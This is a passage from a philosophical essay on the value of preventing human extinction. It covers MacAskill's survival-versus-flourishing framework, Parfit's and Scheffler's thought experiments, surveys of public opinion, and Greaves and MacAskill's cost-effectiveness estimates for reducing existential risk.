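MacAskill's first factor, surviving, means getting through this century without an event that locks in a future of almost no value. Extinction is one such event, and a takeover by machines that create nothing worthwhile is another. The second factor, flourishing, is measured as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. Extinction is worth 0%, and a future is worth 10% if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

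MacAskill's illustration, which he says is close to his own views, puts survival at 80% and achieved value at 10%, for a product of 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise the product to 0.10, and so would raising achieved value from 10% to 12.5% while survival stayed at 80%. A modest improvement in the quality of the future would therefore do as much good as removing every existential risk this century.

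This does not strengthen the case for Option A over Option B on the total view, because a tenth of an enormous value is still enormous. But it makes raising achieved value an alternative to Option B. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million adds a billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A programme that raised achieved value by one 800-millionth of the best feasible future's value would add the same amount.

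### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

MacAskill compares the two kinds of work by their scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring).

If MacAskill's numbers are right, flourishing is a much larger problem than survival in scale. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while guaranteeing that humanity achieves that future if it survives would add 72%, or 36 times as much. The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) gives a ratio of only 1.9 when survival is 65% and achieved value 50%, but 9,801 when survival is 99% and achieved value 1%. If the chance of survival were below 10% and achieved value were still 10%, preventing catastrophe would be the larger problem.

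The argument from neglect is that nearly everyone already wants to survive. The United States government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that price, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Hardly anyone would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival.

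MacAskill admits that tractability is the weakest part of his case. The lack of demand that makes flourishing neglected also makes it hard to promote, and people who stood to lose from some improvements would actively resist them. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for dividing up other solar systems would probably need an international agreement. Much of the work also concerns technologies that don't exist yet, so early efforts may prove irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival.

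They take some comfort from work on AI safety and engineered pandemics, which looked hopeless to them a decade ago and now employs people in dozens of organisations. But a field can grow without solving its problem, and we hear less about fields that never grew.

Their estimates also imply a stronger conclusion than the one they draw. They put the difference in scale at around 100 times and say that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this would make extra work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as extra work on survival, yet they claim only that it is in "at least the same ballpark". MacAskill says he is not confident that flourishing is the higher priority, so he presumably does not put much trust in the estimates.

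Preventing extinction also has the advantage of permanence, since extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it, whereas later generations could abandon a better constitution or a fairer treaty on space. MacAskill addresses this worry in a separate essay, arguing that several plausible events in the near future would have lasting effects. But to match Option B, a reform must still make a difference after most of the future's value has been realised, or change something else that lasts that long.

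### Why abundance might not be enough

The argument depends on achieved value being low. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, defend that claim by asking how many futures would be "mostly great", meaning worth more than half as much as the best feasible one. They call a future a "eutopia" only if it is worth more than 90% as much as the best feasible one, a far stricter standard than Yudkowsky's.

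Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or wherever else they like, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They think this future might have only a tiny fraction of the value that humanity could achieve, even though most people would surely call it great.

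They begin with the past, noting that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, cruel punishments or the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. People with many different moral views also condemn the present. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and socialists to capitalism itself. Humans also raise tens of billions of animals a year in misery. These views can't all be right, but the history shows that a society can do something terrible without noticing.

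A rich and free society could make new mistakes of this kind. It might own digital minds as we own software, or it might give them the vote and soon be run by them because they outnumber humans. Either could be a disaster, depending on which moral view is correct. It might also choose a future of pure bliss when knowledge and friendship matter more, or the reverse.

Pure time preference could do similar damage. At 2% a year, a society in 2100 would accept a benefit the following year in exchange for losing half as much in every year from 2270 onwards. Over a million years, the undiscounted loss would be about 500,000 times the gain. (Moorhouse and MacAskill start the losses in 2250, which is slightly too early for the bargain to appeal at that rate.)

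### Value as a product

One flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future if the future's value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose there are five factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety, the treatment of digital minds and the use of resources, and a future scores 0.9 on each. The average is 0.9 and the product is 0.59. If one score falls to 0.1, the average is still 0.74, but the product drops to 0.066, a loss of almost nine tenths of the value.

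Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person with good health, work and friendships who suffers from severe depression. Her life might be closer to an average life than to the best lives, even though only one thing is wrong with it.

In their toy model, each of the five scores is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 are mostly great. If each society instead scored the same on all five factors, the average would rise to 0.17 and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Some correlation seems likely, because a society that reasons carefully about animals will probably reason carefully about digital minds too. If the scores were still independent but ranged from 0.8 to 1, the average future would be worth 0.59. The model shows how a good society could lose most of its potential, but it is not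 evidence that this will happen.

### Theories with and without a ceiling

Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask which theories of value would make a mostly great future easy to reach. They call these theories "easygoing" and the others "fussy".

On an unbounded theory, more resources can always create more value. If value grows in proportion to resources, as it roughly does on the total view, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling all the reachable galaxies would not be enough either, because some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think nearly all others would produce far less. They cite Dostoevsky, who said that a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic seizure were worth ten years of life, and a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience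 at least twice as intense as the next. We can learn little from such reports about what other kinds of minds could feel, but they suggest that even human experiences differ widely in value.

If value is bounded, meaning that total value has a ceiling, many more futures seem to count as close to the best possible. A common-sense utopia might already get close to the ceiling, in which case settling other galaxies would add little. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a very small part of the total. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line with what humanity adds, so in practice this theory behaves like an unbounded one.

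The ceiling must therefore apply to the difference humanity makes. Suppose that x star systems full of happy people have a value of x ÷ (1 + x). One system is worth 0.5, and 10^22 systems, about as many stars as humanity could reach, are worth almost exactly 1. Now suppose that one of those systems is as bad as each of the others is good. If we value good and bad separately, the good is worth about 1 and the bad −0.5, so one bad system in 10^22 halves the value of the whole future. In proportion, this is like the world spending a few millionths of a cent of its wealth on something harmful.

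If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, one bad system makes almost no difference, and the theory is easygoing. But it also implies, oddly, that a million galaxies of happiness and a million of equally intense misery would cancel out and be no better than extinction. Adding one happy star system would then raise the value from 0 to 0.5, making the future as good as an even chance of the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that such a theory may favour extinction if it puts no limit on how bad things can get, because a small chance of a terrible future then outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one.

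### Should the easygoing theories count for more?

Someone can accept all these technical points and still be more confident that the common-sense utopia is mostly great than that any formula for value is right. On a fussy theory, a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that this seems bizarre. They answer that taking the gamble might be wrong even if it has more value, but many people will deny that it does.

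Someone unsure which theory is right could give each some weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three equally probable theories and, for each, set the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best feasible future at 1. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded theory and 0.8 on each of the two bounded ones. The average is 0.53, so by this method a common-sense utopia is mostly great.

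They reject this method because it makes the weight of a theory depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the method would have had to give the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its former weight when comparing options of a fixed size. The methods they find more plausible give the unbounded theory more influence, which makes the target narrow again. But they also mention an argument for the opposite conclusion. Before knowing what the world is like, someone with an unbounded theory would want it to have the most influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours, and might accept little influence here.

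What humanity should do can depend on the choice of method. Suppose a cautious plan has a 90% chance of leading to a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. The table uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's values for each outcome.

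| Theory | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Average | 0.53 | −333 |

The average strongly favours caution, but almost entirely because one theory gives the worst future a value of −10,000. Under another of their methods, which compares the theories in pairs, the ambitious plan is much better.

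The difficulty of hitting a narrow target also raises the question of whether to aim for it. In April 2026, during a week of debate about the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one reader argued that if humanity will probably miss eutopia anyway, it should make steady improvements instead. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who warned that the way to the best nearby society may lead away from the ideal one. Moorhouse (2026), in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, agreed that it would be a mistake to concentrate power in a few people and hope that they choose well. He hoped that aiming for a great future and improving an ordinary one would mostly involve the same actions.

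Moorhouse also warned that a low percentage need not mean a bleak future. The joy in a world with only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value would still be real, and that world could be far better than ours.

### When both factors depend on the same events

The two factors are not independent. Preventing a great-power war might both lower the risk of extinction and leave better institutions behind. MacAskill and Trammell give an example in which the connection weakens the case for work on survival. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an achieved value of 19%, while the figures for a badly run one are 38% and 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average achieved value is 10%, as in MacAskill's illustration.

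Now suppose that someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. There is a 95% chance that she did so in the badly run world, because 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen there. The expected value of the future she saved is therefore only

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Removing the 20% risk would add about 0.4% of the best feasible value instead of 2%. But in this example, making the badly run world well run would also lower its risk of catastrophe from 38% to 2%, so much of the best work would not belong to either category.

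The connection could also run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell mention that if computers can in principle do much more with the same hardware, AI might be more dangerous and the best feasible future might also be better. Preventing a takeover would then probably save an unusually valuable future. They think this effect is weaker but call the matter debatable.

### Whether the future is good on balance

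The argument for preventing extinction works only if achieved value is positive, which MacAskill and Trammell explicitly assume. If the chance of survival is 80% and achieved value is −10%, the product is −0.08, and raising the chance of survival to 100% lowers it to −0.10. Preventing extinction would then do harm, and the harm would grow with the number of people the future could hold. In the 2026 discussion, a reader complained that the series takes a good future for granted. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely.

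Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, tried to settle the matter. They first imagined today's world spreading into space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but factory-farmed animals probably do not have good lives, and many small wild animals die in pain soon after birth. For each human there are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, total welfare is positive if an animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. With the square root, an insect with 100,000 neurons counts for about 1/900 of a person instead of about 1/900,000.

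This calculation is a poor guide to the distant future, because people might then live in artificial habitats with few insects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on what future people will want. Those people may share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or they may care about things that seem neutral to us. They are very unlikely to value exactly the things we think are bad. Far more people are kind than cruel, so future people will probably spend many more resources deliberately creating happiness than deliberately creating misery.

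Most of the harm would therefore come from indifference. Factory farming arose because people wanted cheap meat, and the animals' suffering was a side effect. A future civilisation might likewise create vast numbers of conscious digital workers and ignore how they felt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer that even slight concern for these workers could prevent much of this harm, and that minds designed to be happy would produce far more welfare per unit of resources than workers would lose through neglect. This is plausible if people choose to make such minds in large numbers. But humane ideas were spreading in 1920 too, and anyone who concluded from this that animals would soon suffer less would have been badly wrong.

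Surviving now could let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option has only moderate value, because the people or machines most likely to fill space with suffering are also the least likely to hold back for moral reasons.

The possibility of aliens gives pessimists another reason to want humanity to survive, because something worse might take its place. Suppose that Ana values human settlement of space at −10 and alien settlement at −15. If aliens would certainly not come after humanity's extinction, extinction is better than survival by 10. If there is an even chance that they would come, it is better by only 2.5, and if the chance is above two-thirds, she should prefer humanity to survive. For an optimist, the possibility of aliens usually makes survival less important, since they might create something good in our absence. This all assumes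 that aliens would share fewer of our values than our descendants would, which is likely, but a pessimist who expects suffering from any powerful civilisation may consider the two about equally bad.

Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, in a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, explain why preventing extinction could be negative in expectation. Much of the dispute is about how to weigh suffering against happiness. The total view implies that a world where everyone is very happy is worse than a world where even more people do nothing but suffer, if the second world also contains enough lives that are barely worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. People who can't accept it may decide that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. A large future would almost certainly contain some extreme suffering, so on that view it is probably bad. But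 the view also implies that the common-sense utopia would be bad if even one of its hundred billion inhabitants suffered badly enough, which is a serious objection to it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that strongly suffering-focused views could make human settlement of space look bad. They claim only that settlement has positive expected value on most views that add up welfare, and that preventing extinction has other benefits, such as encouraging countries to cooperate.

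*No Easy Eutopia* makes their case harder to defend. If great value requires many things to go right, while a single failure is enough to cause great suffering, the value achieved may be small and easily outweighed. It would take a lot of suffering to outweigh 10% of the best feasible value, but only a hundredth as much to outweigh 0.1%.

A moderate view can imply either that survival is good or that it is bad. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of one worth −1. The average is 0.08, so survival is good. If suffering matters three times as much, the bad future is worth −3 and the average is −0.12, so survival is bad. Survival becomes bad once the weight on suffering exceeds 1.8, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the right weight is below that.

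Even people who think the weight is higher have good reasons not to try to cause extinction. They could be mistaken, they would be killing everyone alive, and a failed attempt might leave a crueller world. They would do better to make the worst futures less likely. If the chance of the bad future in the example falls from 10% to 5%, the average becomes 0.14 with equal weights and 0.04 when suffering counts three times as much, so preventing extinction would be worthwhile with either weighting.

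## Imagined extinctions: Parfit's three outcomes and Scheffler's infertile world

Even people who expect the future to be good disagree about how much worse it would be to lose all of humanity than to lose nearly all of it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between that war and extinction was "very much greater".

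Parfit's reason was the length of the history that extinction would cut off. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second. After a war that killed 99% of people, the survivors' descendants could still live out the rest of that history.

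A war that kills 99% of the 8.2 billion people alive causes about 8.1 billion deaths, and killing the survivors too adds 82 million. On the person-affecting view, only these deaths count, so the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as the step from there to extinction. On the total view, Parfit's ranking is correct if more than about 8 billion people would have lived later. Humanity at its present size would add that many in about 60 years. If 10^16 people would have lived later, which Bostrom considered a conservative estimate, the step to extinction is more than a million times as bad as the step before it.

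Parfit's ranking assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. If they had only a 40% chance of doing so, that war would already destroy most of the future's expected value, and even someone who holds the total view should reject the ranking. Pure time preference can also reverse the ranking. At a rate of 1% a year, a century's delay in recovery would reduce the weight of all later births from the equivalent of 13 billion present lives to about 5 billion. Someone who judges outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives would regret extinction only if later people would have been happier than people so far.

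Parfit did not claim to have a complete theory behind his ranking. He thought the non-identity problem forces us to accept some principle about the quality and quantity of lives, regardless of who lives them. But he had not found one that avoids what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. So he pointed out that people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness could agree with him about extinction for other reasons.

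Someone can agree with Parfit and still reject Option B, which cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. Option B is better than Option A, saving 1,000 people, only if losing the future is at least as bad as about 92 billion deaths. For that to be true, the step from the 99% war to extinction would have to be more than 11 times as bad as the step from peace to the 99% war. Someone who thinks it is only twice as bad should still choose Option A.

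### How the public compares the outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Most ranked the outcome with no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and only these participants then judged which of the two differences was greater.

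Some participants read a bare description of the outcomes, and others read one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In the last, participants read that, unless everyone died, humanity would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

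Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the percentage in each group who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction was the greater.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare description | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
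| Sterility instead of death | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues explain the low figures in the first row by saying that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. There is good evidence that people neglect the long term, since the reminder alone roughly doubled agreement in both countries. There is less evidence that they focus on the victims. Nobody dies in the sterility version, yet most participants still thought that 80% of people becoming sterile was a bigger step than the remaining 20% becoming sterile and humanity ending. Among Americans, agreement was not statistically significantly higher in this version than with the bare description.

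The promise of a very good future had the largest effect, but participants were told several things at once: that the future would be long and happy, that the survivors were certain to recover, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Any of these could have led a participant to agree with Parfit, so the 77% cannot all be counted as supporters of the total view. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked directly whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

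The same Americans expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse. Some of the disagreement with Parfit may therefore come from different predictions about the future rather than different values.

In Britain and the United States, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to agree with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to his view. They may be right, but the test measures a general habit, not how carefully people had thought about extinction.

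The question also sets a low bar for agreeing with Parfit. With 80% dead instead of 99%, the step to extinction is the greater one if losing the future is as bad as about 5 billion deaths. Option B is better only if that loss is nearly 20 times as large, so even participants who agreed with Parfit might have preferred to save the 1,000 people.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly about priorities. About two thirds of their American participants and 70% of their Chinese ones said that extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. Of 185 Americans asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median participant wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on it, or roughly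 $11 trillion a year. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, ahead of only transport and car crashes and behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Participants ranked extinction low even though they did not think it very unlikely. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. They said the chance would have to be about 30% or 40% to make extinction the top priority. That threshold seems too high even on the person-affecting view. A 5% chance means about 410 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year, which is not far below the number of children under five who now die each year from all causes. Whether extinction should be the top priority also depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk.

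Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. These participants then gave a median threshold of 9.5% for extinction, compared with 20% among people who had not considered the city. But they gave preventing extinction no higher priority when they had to choose between it and other issues. Teaching other participants about expected value for 10 to 15 minutes did not raise the priority they gave it either. Coleman and colleagues suspect that these judgments are relatively fixed.

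Surveys like these can show when philosophers are mistaken about what most people believe, and a democracy has reason to consult the surveys before spending trillions of dollars. They are much weaker evidence about which view of extinction is right, since even a stable majority could be wrong. In Britain, a short description of the future raised agreement with Parfit from 23% to 77%, and it is hard to say which figure better represents what people think.

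### Scheffler's two scenarios

Parfit compared outcomes from the outside, whereas Scheffler (2012), in his lectures *The Afterlife*, asked how people would live if they knew humanity was about to end. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death. He later revised these lectures for *Death and the Afterlife*.

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. Scheffler thinks people would be appalled, and that many of their own activities would come to seem less worthwhile to them. Hardly anyone, he thinks, would say that the disaster doesn't matter because they won't be there to see it, and few would add up the happiness and suffering it would prevent.

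Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and most of its value lies in the people it would help over a long period. Political reform and new public buildings would also lose their point. Novelists and scholars would lose their future readers, and people who keep up a tradition would have nobody to pass it on to. Many people would also decide not to have children. Yet researchers now work cheerfully on cures they don't expect to live to see.

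The asteroid also kills everyone's friends and children, which would be terrible even if the rest of humanity survived. To remove this complication, Scheffler borrows a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody need die early, but there will be no more people. In the novel, most people sink into apathy, and the government opens pornography shops because they are losing interest even in sex. Scheffler finds it plausible that such a world would suffer from widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". His argument is roughly this:

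1. If people learned that humanity would soon die out, they would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities and care less about them.
2. This would happen even if nobody died early and the last generation had good care in old age.
3. People do not react in this way to the fact that they and everyone they know will die.
4. So, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival does.

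Scheffler calls the first step the afterlife conjecture. He offers no evidence for it beyond its plausibility and James's novel. The review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also treats the conjecture as an assumption, from which a striking result follows if it is accurate.

Scheffler then considers whether people's activities would really be worth less, or would only seem so. He imagines that someone in the infertile world could take a drug that made her falsely believe humanity would continue. She would probably not think the drug could make her work worthwhile again. This suggests that people think the value of their work depends on whether there will actually be later people, not just on believing there will be. But Scheffler admits that they could be wrong about this.

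### Which activities would keep their point

Scheffler lists some exceptions. People in the infertile world would still want relief from severe pain. Friendship would still matter, though friends might have less to share if they had lost interest in everything else. Games may not be an exception, even though the end of humanity can't make putting a hotel on a Monopoly board any more pointless than it already is. Scheffler suspects that people enjoy games partly as a rest from things that really matter, so games might lose their appeal when little else seems important. That would be a problem for Suits, who thought that games could occupy people with no needs.

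Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that both scenarios might preserve value and meaning. Many ordinary activities support this view. A woman who plays in a string quartet because she loves the music has the same reason to play it next week, whether or not anyone will play it in 200 years. Nurses would still have patients, and even cancer research would keep much of its point for decades, because the youngest people in an infertile world could live another 80 years and would need the cure most when they were old.

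Other critics accept that some projects would lose their value but think that people could find enough worthwhile ones to replace them. No one's life would then have to go worse overall, although it would still be appropriate to lament the end of humanity. Another suggestion is that Scheffler underestimates how much people care about a good ending. An asteroid strike is a very bad ending, so the lack of successors may not be the only reason it horrifies people. A last generation with decades to prepare might manage a better ending.

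Scheffler considers whether people in the novel despair because they had expected humanity to continue. He doubts that they would fare better if they had grown up knowing it would end, and thinks they might never gain confidence in what they do. He more or less admits that this is a guess, and people may instead adapt to a fact they have always known, as they do to their own mortality.

Humanity will end eventually. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. People find this funny, but on Scheffler's view Alvy's reaction might be reasonable if the end were due soon after his death. Scheffler says that people need humanity to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time, but not forever. He can't explain the difference, and speculates that people don't know how to think about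 billions of years.

The timing of extinction matters for cancer research because a cure found a billion years before the end will help far more people than one found a month before it. This reason doesn't apply to reading a novel or eating a good dinner. If these are worth doing when humanity will end in a billion years, they seem worth doing when it will end in 80. Scheffler's conjecture is therefore most convincing for work that benefits later people. People in an infertile world might well stop enjoying their dinners too, but more likely because they were grieving than because they had realized that dinners were no longer worthwhile.

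### Reasons that do not count extra happy lives

The most obvious reason to prevent extinction is that it would probably kill everyone alive. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches the question as a contractualist, someone who thinks an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Because people who never exist can't reject anything, she counts the pain, early death and psychological distress of existing people as reasons against extinction, but not the loss of future lives or of civilisation. On this view, extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

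If only existing people count, Option A is still better by about twelve to one. The despair Scheffler conjectures would add to the harm, but not enough to change the result. Suppose a programme lowered the chance of permanent infertility by 1 in 100 million. Even if infertility took all the value out of everyone's remaining life, the programme would be no better for existing people than Option B. If a catastrophe killed everyone without warning, nobody would feel that despair, though many of their projects would still have failed.

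Scheffler also thinks that the existence of future people matters to us in its own right, not only because it keeps present people motivated. In his view, to value something is normally to see reasons to preserve it. Johann Frick makes a similar idea central to his account of extinction. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. This is different from wanting as many happy people as possible. Someone who loves the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it, but need not want as many speakers as possible.

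This reason explains why a painless, voluntary extinction could still be a great loss. It also raises the question of what has to survive. Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons would be enough if it appeared just as humans died out. He thinks they might be some consolation, especially if they shared our values, but doubts that most people would find this as good as human survival.

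Parfit described a further reason why extinction would be extremely bad, based on what Sidgwick had called "ideal goods", which are the sciences, the arts, and moral progress, including progress towards a just worldwide community. On this view, the highest achievements would come in future centuries, and extinction would prevent them. Parfit expected the most progress in non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. The argument is weaker if Bostrom is right that the most important discoveries could run out within about a decade of superintelligence, although a just world community might take much longer to achieve.

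Participants in Coleman and colleagues' surveys gave similar reasons. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first and third of these don't depend on extra happy lives having value.

It is hard to say how large a sacrifice the value of humanity or of its achievements could justify, because we have no measure of how many lives either is worth. Anyone who prefers Option B to Option A, and who thinks that a change in risk matters in proportion to its size, should also accept a scaled-up version of the choice and let a billion people die to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On the total view, that could be the right choice. But someone who values humanity as she values a language or a great tradition could reasonably refuse, and still think humanity's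 survival worth a good deal of money and some lives.

These reasons also depend much less on how long or how large the future is. Scheffler's reason requires a future long enough for present projects to make sense, which may be only a few centuries. Ideal goods require time for the highest achievements, but not 10^23 people alive at once. Scheffler reports that the philosopher James Lenman sees no impersonal reason to prefer later extinction to earlier, since humans must die out at some point. Lenman does think each generation has its own reasons to want extinction to come later, though other considerations can outweigh them. Someone who accepts only reasons like these might sacrifice a lot to get humanity safely through the next few centuries, and very little to settle other galaxies.

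In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner, cited by Matthew Rendall, estimated the cost of extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. By that estimate, Option B is worth $6 million. But $600 trillion is less than $100,000 for each person then alive, under a hundredth of the $10 million the US government assigns to a statistical life. At $10 million each, the 82 lives Option B saves in expectation are worth $820 million, not counting future people, the value of humanity or the loss of its achievements.

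## Money given now to prevent extinction: Greaves and MacAskill's estimate and its critics

The example has so far assumed that options A and B cost the same. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate what money can buy on each side. They defend a strong form of longtermism, on which nothing about our present actions matters more than their effects on the far future, which starts about a century from now. A later version appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), alongside chapters by critics.

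Greaves and MacAskill used insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria, as their benchmark for near-term good. The nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and it seemed hard to do better with anything backed by rigorous evidence. At that price, Option A would cost $4 million.

### What $100 can do

The benefit of preventing extinction depends on how many people would live if humanity survived. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24, which they thought any reasonable person would accept as a minimum. Their low estimate, 10^18, is based on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. Their restricted estimate is Newberry's Earth-only figure of 10^14. All three are far smaller than Bostrom's count for the supercluster.

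Their most detailed example is asteroid detection. NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996, and by 2012 it had spent $71 million and found over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Finding the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide might cost another $1.2 billion. The chance that one of them hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that early warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth. The $1.2 billion therefore lowers the risk of extinction by

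1/150,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 300 billion.

Each $100 buys one 12-millionth of that reduction. With 10^24 future lives at stake, that saves about 300,000 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 for $100 spent on bednets.

Greaves and MacAskill made similar estimates for pandemics and advanced AI. For pandemics, they supposed that the risk of extinction this century is 1 in 22,000, and that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of that risk. For AI, they supposed that the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction is at least 0.1%, and that spending $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. The last column of the table shows how many future lives there must be for each programme to match bednets.

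| Programme | Cut in risk per $100 | Lives saved if 10^24 to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 | Future lives needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey to 2012 | 5 × 10^-16 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Remaining large asteroids | 2.8 × 10^-19 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Pandemics | 1.8 × 10^-16 | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| AI | 10^-12 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |

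If the future holds 10^18 or more lives, all the programmes do more good per dollar than bednets. If it holds 10^14, the AI programme is the only one still open to donors that does. Greaves and MacAskill admitted they had no hard quantitative evidence for their AI estimate, but even if $1 billion prevented only 1/4,000 as many AI catastrophes as they assumed, it would do as much good as the same amount spent on bednets.

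Whether Option B is generous depends on which risk the money is spent on. For the $4 million that Option A costs, their AI figures imply a reduction in risk of 4 in 100 million, four times what Option B offers. The same money spent on asteroids would lower the risk by only about 1 in 90 trillion.

### Objections to the estimate

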